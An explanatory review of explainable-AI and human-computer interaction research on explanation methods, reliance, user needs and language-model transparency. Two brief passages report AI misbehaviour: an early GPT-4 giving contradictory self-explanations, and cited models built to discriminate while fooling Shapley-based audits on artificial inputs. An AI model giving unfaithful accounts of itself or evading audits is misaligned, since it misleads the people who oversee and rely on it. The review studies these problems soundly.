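# Explainable AI and human-computer interaction: what studies of explanation imply for the design of transparency in AI systems

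## What it means to explain an AI system to someone

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers. HCI researchers test whether people believe an AI system's explanation and whether it helps them make better decisions.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrated explanation with the example of a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has the flu. Beside the prediction, the doctor sees a short list of weighted symptoms from the patient's history. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. They argue that the doctor can compare these reasons with medical knowledge before accepting or rejecting the prediction.

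The doctor has to notice when the prediction is wrong, but the list of symptoms shows only what influenced the model. If the patient's record omits something important, the highlighted symptoms may look just as sensible as they would for a correct diagnosis. Other people want different things from the same list. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the outcome the model had to predict. A developer who saw "patient ID" at the top of the list would know that the model was useless in a clinic, whatever its test score.

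### What a system does and how it works

Transparency means giving people the information they need to understand what a system can do, how it works and how to use or contest it. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) defines it similarly, but notes that the field has no agreed definition and that the right amount of transparency depends on the person and their goal. For example, someone generating a poem for fun may need very little information.

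Functional understanding is knowing a system's purpose and which inputs lead to which outputs. Mechanistic understanding is knowing the parts and processes that produce those outputs. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrates the difference with an example from psychology. The functional explanation for an alarm clock's beeping is that its owner set it for a certain time, and the mechanistic explanation is that a circuit has closed between the buzzer and the power source.

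Researchers disagree about whether the flu explanation offers mechanistic or functional understanding. Liao and Wortman Vaughan place explanations of outputs among the approaches that mainly support mechanistic understanding. Páez had earlier argued that methods like the one Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, which vary the input and observe how the output changes, don't show how the model works internally. On this view, they show that sneezing goes with a flu prediction but give no reason to think the pattern will hold for next year's patients. Páez seems right about the classification, but functional knowledge may still be more useful to some people. A doctor, for example, may benefit more from knowing which patients the model tends to misdiagnose than from any account of its internals.

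A mental model is a person's picture of what a system can do and how it works. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a search engine, for example, will expect every reference it produces to exist. People form these mental models before any designer explains the system to them, partly from news coverage and marketing. Liao and Wortman Vaughan warn that mental models are hard to change even when people know of evidence against them.

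### Trust, reliance and catching errors

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of following its output. A doctor may distrust a triage tool and follow it anyway because there is no time during the shift to question it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on a system well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for trust and willingness to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

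Invented numbers can illustrate the other terms. Suppose the flu model assesses 100 patients and gets 80 right. The doctor accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects four. Rejecting a right answer is underreliance. The doctor also accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is overreliance. The doctor rejects the other eight wrong answers but finds the correct diagnosis in only five of those cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines error recovery as the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects and replaces with the correct one. Here it is five in 20, or 25%, because rejecting a wrong answer without finding the correct one does not count.

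Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a doctor who accepts every answer will score 80% without exercising any judgement. This is why Raees and Papangelis object to treating agreement with an accurate system as a success.

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The doctor in the example ends with 76 + 5 = 81 correct diagnoses. If the doctor alone would have managed 70, the pair has just achieved it. More generally, where each case has one right answer, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *g* the share of its right answers that the person accepts and *r* the rate of error recovery. Then:

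joint accuracy = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

The person and the AI together do better than the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than they reject of its correct ones, which means (1 − *a*) × *r* must be larger than *a* × (1 − *g*). This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose.

Cohen and colleagues gave people difficult visual puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People solved 24.6% on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% when they saw the AI's answer, depending on what accompanied it. The best group accepted 75.8% of the AI's right answers and solved 37.5% of the puzzles it got wrong, which combine to give the group's 60.5% score. Seeing the AI's answers more than doubled people's scores, but even the best group scored only 0.5 percentage points higher than the AI alone.

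### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of an AI system's output is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge makes a decision with legal consequences while weighing reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

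People can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. In their hypothetical example, a text classifier's explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers and perform better, though the highlights have no connection with how the classifier works. A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless to the person reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be strictly faithful, and want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation needs to be for a given use.

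*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that doctors based their trust in a model on whether its explanations matched their own medical knowledge. One doctor wrote of checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". Laypeople tended to rely on a faithfulness score shown with the explanation, though that tendency was not always statistically significant. The doctors' check tests whether an explanation is plausible. It will expose a model that diagnoses from ID numbers if the explanation accurately reports this, but it will also pass any sensible-looking explanation, even one that misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

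### From expert systems to user studies

The wish for explanations goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned with rules supplied by specialists. One of these, Stanford's MYCIN, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that an English version might partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

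*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes the more developed version. When MYCIN requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed the rule that needed the fact, the conditions already established, and the conclusion that might follow. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of reasoning. HOW showed where an earlier conclusion had come from, and in one sample session the reply was "You said so", meaning that the physician had supplied the information.

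Early expert systems such as MYCIN could explain a conclusion by printing the rules they had used to reach it. These explanations were about as faithful as explanations get, but they were still unsatisfying. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, cites a MYCIN rule under which an infected patient who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. MYCIN could print the rule, but nothing in the program represented why living there should matter. Critics came to speak of the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that replaying a program's steps is enough to explain them. From the mid-1980s, a second generation of systems tried to adapt explanations to the user's knowledge and goals, and some borrowed from computer tutoring.

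People have long wanted explanations from AI systems. MYCIN's builders surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. According to Mueller and colleagues, they ranked never making an incorrect diagnosis 14th out of 15.

Expert systems then fell out of favour, and research on explanation declined with them. The same review calls the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "explainability winter". Interest revived in the mid-2010s as machine-learning models spread. These models learn from data and have no hand-written rules to print, and their own developers often could not say how a model reached an output. Researchers therefore devised many methods for extracting or approximating the reasons, including the one behind the flu example.

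Explanations do not always help people make better decisions with AI. Liao and Wortman Vaughan report that HCI studies have repeatedly found that explanations make people more likely to follow wrong outputs. In one of their earlier experiments, showing people the internals of a simple linear regression made them worse at catching its mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in decision performance between people who had AI advice with explanations and people who had the advice alone.

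Newer results are only slightly more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). However, an average effect near zero can hide large differences between tasks. Cohen and colleagues found that explanations from a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% on logic questions from a law-school admission test, while the same kind of help had no measurable effect on visual puzzles.

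### What a language model changes

The flu model takes a record and returns a diagnosis, and most older research assumes a system that works roughly this way. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text in response to almost any request. Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe several ways this makes transparency harder, in a research roadmap they offer as a starting point.

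People may use the same search assistant for many purposes, such as planning a trip, researching a report or writing a poem, which require very different degrees of accuracy. The model's abilities are also hard to predict, even for its creators, until somebody tries a given input. The same prompt can produce a different answer the second time, and an update from the provider can change the behaviour again, so a user's accurate mental model may go out of date without the user noticing.

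Companies keep most of the powerful models proprietary, and outsiders often cannot inspect the internals or the training data, which rules out many explanation methods. The company that trains a model is also frequently not the one that deploys it. A software firm may adapt the model for hospitals, and a doctor may adapt it further by how they word a prompt. Liao and Wortman Vaughan therefore distinguish the original model, the adapted model and the application around it. An evaluation of the original may be irrelevant to an auditor who has to approve the application.

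A language model will fluently explain its own answer when asked, but the explanation may have little to do with what produced the answer. The roadmap reproduces an example from an early version of GPT-4. Asked for professions whose default form in Portuguese is feminine, the model included "teacher" in its list. In a new session, it translated "the teacher" with a masculine noun and, when asked why, answered that the default gender is usually masculine. Each reply sounds reasonable alone, but the two contradict each other. MYCIN's explanations, by contrast, were faithful to the program but often unhelpful.

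Liao and Wortman Vaughan sort the existing means of providing transparency into four approaches, none of which transfers cleanly:

| Approach | What it gives people | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Model reporting | Documentation of training data, intended uses and limits, often as a standard "model card" | Nobody can list every use in advance, and providers often withhold training details |
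| Publishing evaluation results | Measured performance, overall and for particular groups or conditions | A benchmark with over 200 tasks may mean little to someone with one task in mind |
| Providing explanations | Reasons for an output, or an account of the model's overall logic | Many methods do not scale or need access to internals, and the model's own account may be unfaithful |
| Communicating uncertainty | A sign of how likely an output is to be wrong | The model's built-in probabilities concern wording, so a correct answer with many synonyms can look uncertain |

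The opacity of neural networks was a concern in 2023, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the networks behind these models as largely opaque. What people receive with an answer has changed more. Researchers now test the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer, as an explanation in itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares the full trace with a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer.

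The roadmap anticipated applications in which several models and tools interact. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) examines how early adopters who build systems from multiple language-model agents think about transparency. When a user of such a system asks why something happened, the question may be about any one of the models or about how someone connected them.

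## Finding out who needs to know what

Explanations of AI systems have mostly gone to the people who build the systems. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how organisations had used them. The most common audience was machine-learning engineers, who used explanations to debug models before release. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five gave explanations to engineers, three gave them to loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators, and none gave them to loan applicants.

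Engineers at a company building software to read drivers' facial expressions used the tools to see which parts of an image influenced their model. They found that the detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because cheeks usually rise when people smile. This finding helps an engineer fix the detector but is of no use to a driver.

Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations from end users. Some explanations contradicted what specialists knew, some took too long to compute, and some risked exposing the training data. One organisation in the insurance industry wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow, and many of the drivers it picked out were outliers who influenced everybody's premium. Organisations also had no way to decide what an explanation was for. Bhatt and colleagues advise them to identify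 who will receive an explanation, ask those people what they need in order to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and find out what they will do with the explanation.

The imbalance persists with generative AI. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. Only 28% of end users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The groups gave similar importance ratings to 13 kinds of information, averaging 82 to 84 out of 100, but end users were less likely to say that they were getting it. On average, 47% of end users who gave a definite answer said that their AI tool provided a given kind of information, compared with 65% of builders and 60% of policymakers.

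Some of this gap may arise because people don't find information that already exists. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of end users said that privacy information was available, and Smith and colleagues suspect that builders know better where to look. Only 29% of end users, compared with 73% of builders, had heard of or used a system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's workings, limits and risks. A company could therefore publish everything its customers want to know without most of them finding it.

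In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) surveyed software developers and found a growing need for explanatory tools that existing tools do not meet. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of news recommendation engineers, cites earlier evidence that data scientists often trust explanatory tools too much and misuse them.

### Roles, knowledge and tasks

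Designers often begin by listing people's roles. Liao and Wortman Vaughan, for instance, name model developers, business decision-makers, application developers, end users, people affected by the system, and regulators and auditors. Such a list helps designers notice who has been left out. For a language model, it should include readers of an article written with the model's help and anyone the article mentions.

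A person's role is a limited guide to what they need to know. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) points out that a doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a diagnostic model, although they know different things and face different decisions. An auditor may need to examine individual cases as closely as a developer does, but with much less training in machine learning. Ranking people from novice to expert doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores what they have learned from experience.

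Suresh and colleagues describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (as in a textbook), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. Needs range from long-term goals to immediate tasks. A nurse with no training in machine learning may know from experience which patients' records tend to be incomplete. A designer who learns this could show the nurse the data behind a prediction, because the nurse is likely to notice what is missing.

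Smith and colleagues' results also suggest asking people about their tasks, because job titles alone don't predict what information they will want. When end users, builders and policymakers were all given the same low-stakes information task, each group most often chose sources, an explanation and a confidence indicator as the most useful information. When end users then considered a health question, the share choosing a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to choose a model for a product, the share who wanted at least one item about governance, such as training data or independent audits, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers showed no such shift when their second task was to check a chatbot's answer for a policy briefing.

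### The question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, start from the flu explanation that Ribeiro and colleagues had used and doubt that a list of weighted symptoms gives a doctor what they need. They propose treating each need for explanation as a question that somebody might ask. To build a "question bank", they reviewed the existing explanation methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and added questions about the system's data, output and performance. The result has nine categories, illustrated here with the flu model:

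| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Which patients' records did the developers use to train it? |
| Output | What does a "flu" result mean, and what should I do with it? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and for which patients? |
| How | What does it generally base its predictions on? |
| Why | Why did it predict flu for this patient? |
| Why not | Why didn't it predict a cold? |
| What if | What would it predict if this patient were also tired? |
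| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would turn "flu" into "no flu"? |
| How to still be this | How much could the record change before the prediction did? |

They then interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, whose products included tools for clinical decisions and supply chains. The practitioners listed questions that their users asked and went through the categories on cards. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Another 22 were specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 included questions about what a term meant, why the system used particular data, how it would change and how other people had fared with it.

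Existing methods also gave poor answers to some questions that the bank did cover. Practitioners said the methods could answer "why" but not "why not", although people tend to ask for reasons when they expected a different result. A designer of a sales tool had tried LIME, the method behind the flu example. It could give "boot cut" as the reason a garment would not sell, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Users who asked about performance wanted to know whether the system was good enough for their purpose and what kinds of mistake it made, and they couldn't learn either from an accuracy score.

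Why someone asks a question can matter as much as what they ask. Users of the supply-chain tool asked why it predicted a late delivery because the cause of the delay determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. An explanation that separated out the causes they could act on would be more useful to them than one that ranked every influence on the prediction.

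The questions in the question bank came from designers at one company and not directly from users, a weakness its creators acknowledge. The designers recalled only three user questions in the "what if" and "how to be" categories, yet several thought that features that answered such questions would be valuable. People may not request a kind of explanation they have never seen, so a count of their questions can underestimate its value.

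### What users of a bird app wanted

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people who used Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The participants ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who did not know that Merlin used AI to people who worked with AI every day.

The interviewers showed participants a survey based on the question bank. For every question, most or all participants said that they knew the answer or were curious about it. But they showed much less interest when the interviewers then asked how much effort they would make to find out. One participant said, "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way". Only those who knew a lot about AI or were especially keen on birds would seek out technical details. A team that asks users which questions on a list interest them should therefore expect users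 to choose all of them.

Questions about using the app produced more specific answers. Six participants wanted to know what Merlin could and couldn't do, and eight wanted to see its confidence in each identification. Four wanted more detail so that they could check the answer. For example, one participant wanted the app to highlight the part of the recording it had identified, because users can't tell which sound that is when several birds are singing at once. Participants made these requests before seeing any examples of explanations.

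Kim and colleagues then showed participants mock-ups of explanations. Fourteen said they would use them to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Four hoped to learn how to take better photos or recordings for the app. One of these four objected that heatmaps might not help with this, asking, "Does it make you take a different photo?" The interest in learning may be specific to apps that, like Merlin, perform their task better than most of their users can. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study recorded only how participants intended to use them.

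The IBM designers had repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users could not tell what to do with them. But Merlin's users asked for them, as did the end users in Smith and colleagues' survey, where the rated importance of confidence scores exceeded their reported availability by 55 points. Both findings can be right, because interviews and surveys only establish that people want a number, and people can want one without knowing how to act on it.

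### From questions to a design

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the question bank into a four-step procedure: collect users' questions, group and rank them, match each important group to information that could answer it, and then design and evaluate. The team tried it on a system that predicts patients' risk of events such as an unplanned hospital admission, and interviewed nine doctors and research nurses.

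**Collecting questions.** The interviewers first asked how participants assessed patients' risks and what they did to prevent admissions. They then asked participants to imagine an AI system that helped with this work. What would they want to understand about it, and what would it have to answer for them to feel comfortable using it? After each question, the interviewers asked why the person wanted to know and what a good answer would look like. Participants came up with 54 questions, between three and 12 each. One asked what had been done for similar patients who did well, to compare their own plan for a patient with what had worked before.

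The team sorted the questions into the bank's categories and ranked the categories by number of questions. Some questions had to be translated, because clinicians asked about a patient's other illnesses or social circumstances where the bank uses the word "why". The team separately analysed people's reasons for asking, since two people can ask the same question for different purposes. It arrived at five requirements. The system should help clinicians discover something non-obvious about a patient, choose a next step, decide whether the patient needs more of their time and judge whether a particular prediction is reliable. It should also increase their confidence in using the system. The last requirement is risky, because a design can satisfy it by making people trust wrong predictions.

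**Matching questions to information.** Designers and engineers then met to agree on what they could show. Four categories had priority:

| What clinicians asked | Participants who asked | What the team chose to show |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this patient at risk? | 9 of 9 | The patient's risk factors, ranked by their effect on the prediction |
| How could the risk be reduced? | 6 of 9 | Factors that would most lower the predicted risk if they changed |
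| What data did the model learn from? | 5 of 9 | The source, size and demographics of the data, and what was missing |
| How well does it perform? | 4 of 9 | The model's uncertainty about each prediction |

People who asked about the model's performance wanted to know which patients it handled badly. The engineers doubted that general statements about this would be reliable, so they offered a measure of uncertainty for each patient instead. But a model can be wrong about a whole group of patients while reporting low uncertainty, and then the uncertainty display would not warn anyone.

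For the question about reducing risk, the first prototype showed the algorithm's direct output, a list of factors and how much changing each one would lower the predicted risk. Some factors, such as a past emergency visit, could not be changed. One clinician had already said in the interviews that suggestions must be actionable: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting unchangeable factors, and the team linked the others to practical help. "Smoking" now led to programmes for quitting, and "pneumonia risk" to information about a vaccine and a way to order it.

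The redesign is clearly better, but it does not fully answer the clinicians' question. They asked how to reduce a patient's risk, and the algorithm identifies what would reduce the *predicted* risk. These can differ because a model may rely on patterns that are not causes, a problem that Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees also raised. Justifying the vaccine therefore requires medical evidence. Liao, Pribić and colleagues withheld the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so the example shows that the process can improve a design but not that clinicians made better decisions with it.

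### Repeating the first steps for a language model

The question bank is still in use. *SimXAI* (2026), for example, draws on it for the tasks in a study of conversational explanations. But the bank's creators built it for predictive systems and expected other products to raise new kinds of question. Language models also make it tempting to skip the interviews, give people a chat box and see what they type.

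Chat logs can mislead a team about what users need to know. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people could question a language-model assistant about another model's loan predictions, and they sent it 1,946 messages. Around 40% were based on five questions that the researchers had suggested. Others were greetings or requests for the assistant's own opinion on whether an applicant was creditworthy. A team that counted these messages would partly be counting its own suggestions, and it might mistake requests for a second opinion for requests to explain the prediction.

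Without suggestions, though, people may not ask much. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports a pilot in which lay users of a planning tool struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) collected 358 questions that people without AI expertise asked about explanations of an image classifier. Many were about basic machine-learning concepts, but some went further, asking, for example, what would happen if something blocked an important part of the animal in the picture.

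Other studies asked people what they want to know about language models. Participants in *From keywords to semantics* (2025), a study of dataset search, wanted to know where the model searches, what its limits are and how confident it is. End users in Smith and colleagues' focus group also asked for sources and confidence scores, and wanted to know where their data goes and who is accountable for it. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some chatbot users asked to see the model's reasoning, while others wanted this to be optional.

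Suppose that an insurer is planning a chatbot to tell customers what their health policies cover. A software firm builds it on another company's language model, and it searches the policy documents before answering. The team could show customers a sample answer, such as "Your policy covers ten physiotherapy sessions", and ask what they would want to know before booking. It could show the firm's developers a wrong answer and ask what they would need in order to fix it. For an auditor, it could start from the decision to approve the chatbot or not. The questions below are invented, but they follow the needs that these studies report:

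| Matter | Customer | Application developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Which clause says this? | Did the search miss the clause, or did the model misread it? | How often do the cited clauses support the answers? |
| Limits | What shouldn't I ask it about? | Which errors can we fix by changing the instructions? | Are errors more common for some groups of customers? |
| Certainty | Should I phone someone before I book? | When should the chatbot pass a customer to a person? | How often are its confident answers right? |
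| Change | Will this answer still hold next month? | What changed when the provider updated the model? | Can I reproduce an answer from last March? |
| Personal data | Who can see what I type about my health? | What does the model's provider store? | Does actual storage match what customers were told? |

The auditor's questions about basis, certainty and change correspond to the three checks in *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes auditing as testing whether outputs are factually grounded, well calibrated and reproducible. The questions about change barely fit the nine categories. Users were already asking them in 2020, but they matter more when another company can change the model a product runs on.

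If the chatbot could also file claims, the team would need to collect questions about sequences of actions. *From Features to Actions* (2026) gives examples of such questions, including why an agent chose a tool and why it failed to recover from an error. A customer whose claim went to the wrong department would want to know which step went wrong, and an explanation of the chatbot's last message might not help.

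### Whether audit tools can explain things to users

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that techniques for auditing and debugging do not automatically work as explanations for users. In their view, people understand a system when it gives them something stable that they can inspect, change and hold the system to.

They illustrate this with a clinic deciding which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The clinic's rule gives one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised level of troponin (a protein measured in a blood test) and half a point for being over 65. It subtracts a point if the pain has a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least two points are referred. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. If the blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises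 to 2.5, and everyone can see why the decision changed. The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

The dialogue is invented, so it cannot show how often real chatbots fail in this way, but other work supports the argument. The hospital team's first panel displayed an algorithm's direct output, and it failed the team's own test of usefulness to clinicians. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) notes that explanations have helped developers find faults before deployment, while people who rely on explanations to make decisions still have difficulties.

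The hospital example also shows that a technical method can become useful to users after some work. In another case, *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) turns the raw logs of programming agents into structured explanations, which outperformed general-purpose explanations from a language model in a human evaluation. These explanations are intended for developers, however, so the evaluation provides little evidence about whether a customer could use them. Even auditors may need technical methods adapted for them, since *LLM-FACETS* describes many existing audit tools as inaccessible to practitioners who cannot program.

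Pafla and colleagues are right that an audit tool's usefulness to its operator doesn't show that it is useful to anyone else. They limit their claim to open-ended chat and accept that a system with editable intermediate steps might do better. But a chatbot's developers could also use an ordinary testing technique. They could run the same case many times, change only the troponin result, and report how often the recommendation changed. This would answer the doctor's question, though only for that case and that version of the model.

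## Choosing the kind of explanation

Once a team knows what questions people have, it can look for an explanation that answers them. Most methods for explaining prediction systems produce one of four kinds of explanation. The invented examples below all explain the same refused loan. The model estimates an 80% risk that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 50%.

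| Kind | What the applicant might read | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Your income added 30 points to the estimated risk, and your debts added 20 | Why did I get this result? |
| Rule | The model refuses 97% of people who earn under £25,000 and owe over £10,000 | When does the model give this result? |
| Counterfactual | With debts of £4,000, you would have got the loan | What would have changed the result? |
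| Similar examples | Here are three past borrowers like you, and whether they repaid | Which earlier cases is mine like? |

### Feature importance

A feature importance explanation scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes how LIME produces the scores in the flu explanation. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of a few symptoms, to match the model's answers as closely as possible. Copies that closely resemble the original record count for more. The weights in the formula become the explanation.

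The scores therefore describe a stand-in for the model, and only for patients similar to this one. Galinkin cites evidence that methods of this type are less consistent than the main alternative when the input changes slightly, so a doctor could see different reasons for two nearly identical patients. Galinkin also describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification. LIME's scores for individual reviews did not help them, but they did better with the weights of a single linear model that imitated the language model across all reviews.

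The other common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain the method before criticising it. The inputs are the players. Let *n* be the number of inputs and *v*(*S*) the model's average prediction when it knows only the inputs in the set *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

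φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) is how much the prediction changes when *i* is added to the inputs in *S*. The fraction weights these differences so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

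Suppose that the loan model uses only income and debt. When it knows neither, it predicts the average risk, 0.30. It predicts 0.50 when it knows only this applicant's income, 0.40 when it knows only the debt, and 0.80 when it knows both. Two inputs have two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
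| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.30** | **0.20** |

The two scores add up to 0.50, the rise from 0.30 to 0.80. Shapley values are popular partly because they are the only way of dividing the total that meets three conditions. Inputs that always make the same difference get the same score, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games equal the sum of the scores for each game. Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists regard the last condition as more of a mathematical convenience than an obvious requirement.

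### What the scores leave out

An applicant who reads that income added 0.30 to the risk will probably want to know how much more they would need to earn. They can't work this out from the score, because it compares them with the average applicant and is calculated without using the bank's limit of 0.50. Two banks' models could make the same four predictions, and so produce the same explanation, even if one would accept the applicant after a £3,000 pay rise and the other only after a £20,000 rise.

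The scores also don't show how the inputs work together. This applicant's low income alone raises the predicted risk by 0.20, and the large debt alone raises it by 0.10. The remaining 0.20 comes from having both at once. The Shapley calculation splits this equally between the two inputs, so the applicant never learns that the combination matters.

Even the sign of a score can mislead. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model whose output is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and *x* has a Shapley value of +2. Someone hoping for a better result might see that their *x* is above average and has a positive score, and try to increase *x*, but any increase would lower the output.

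Another difficulty for developers is that the scores depend on how the data is laid out. Suppose the bank records the same debt twice, once in pounds and once in pence. The predictions don't change, but three inputs now share the credit. If the calculation accounts for how the inputs are related, income's score rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and each debt column gets 0.08. Debt's total falls from 0.20 to 0.17, and anyone reading the columns separately will think that debt barely matters.

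Somebody must also decide how to replace an input that is withheld from the model. One option is to fill in the missing income with the incomes of people who have similar debts. An input that the model doesn't use can then receive a score because it is correlated with one that the model does use. This may help an auditor who suspects that postcode is standing in for race, but it would confuse an applicant. The other option is to draw the missing income from the whole population, regardless of debt. The model may then have to process combinations that never occur in reality, and its outputs for them affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so that the explanations looked fair.

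### Data scientists and their charts

We can't expect an applicant to know all this, but a data scientist might. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find faults in a model. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then planted those problems in census data used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when ages are missing. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38.

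Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Five used SHAP, a software package that calculates Shapley values. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a chart can show exactly what each input contributes. All eleven had a printed tutorial.

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed anything odd about age, and three noticed that two columns held the same information about education. One participant saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

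Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Those who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate the model as unready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated it as closer to ready than not.

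Few participants knew what the scores meant. When asked to describe the axis that showed them, 5.6% did so accurately for charts of single predictions and 1.9% for each of the other two chart types. Around half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them thought it showed the model's predictions. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users. This is a reason to consider a simpler model when it performs as well.

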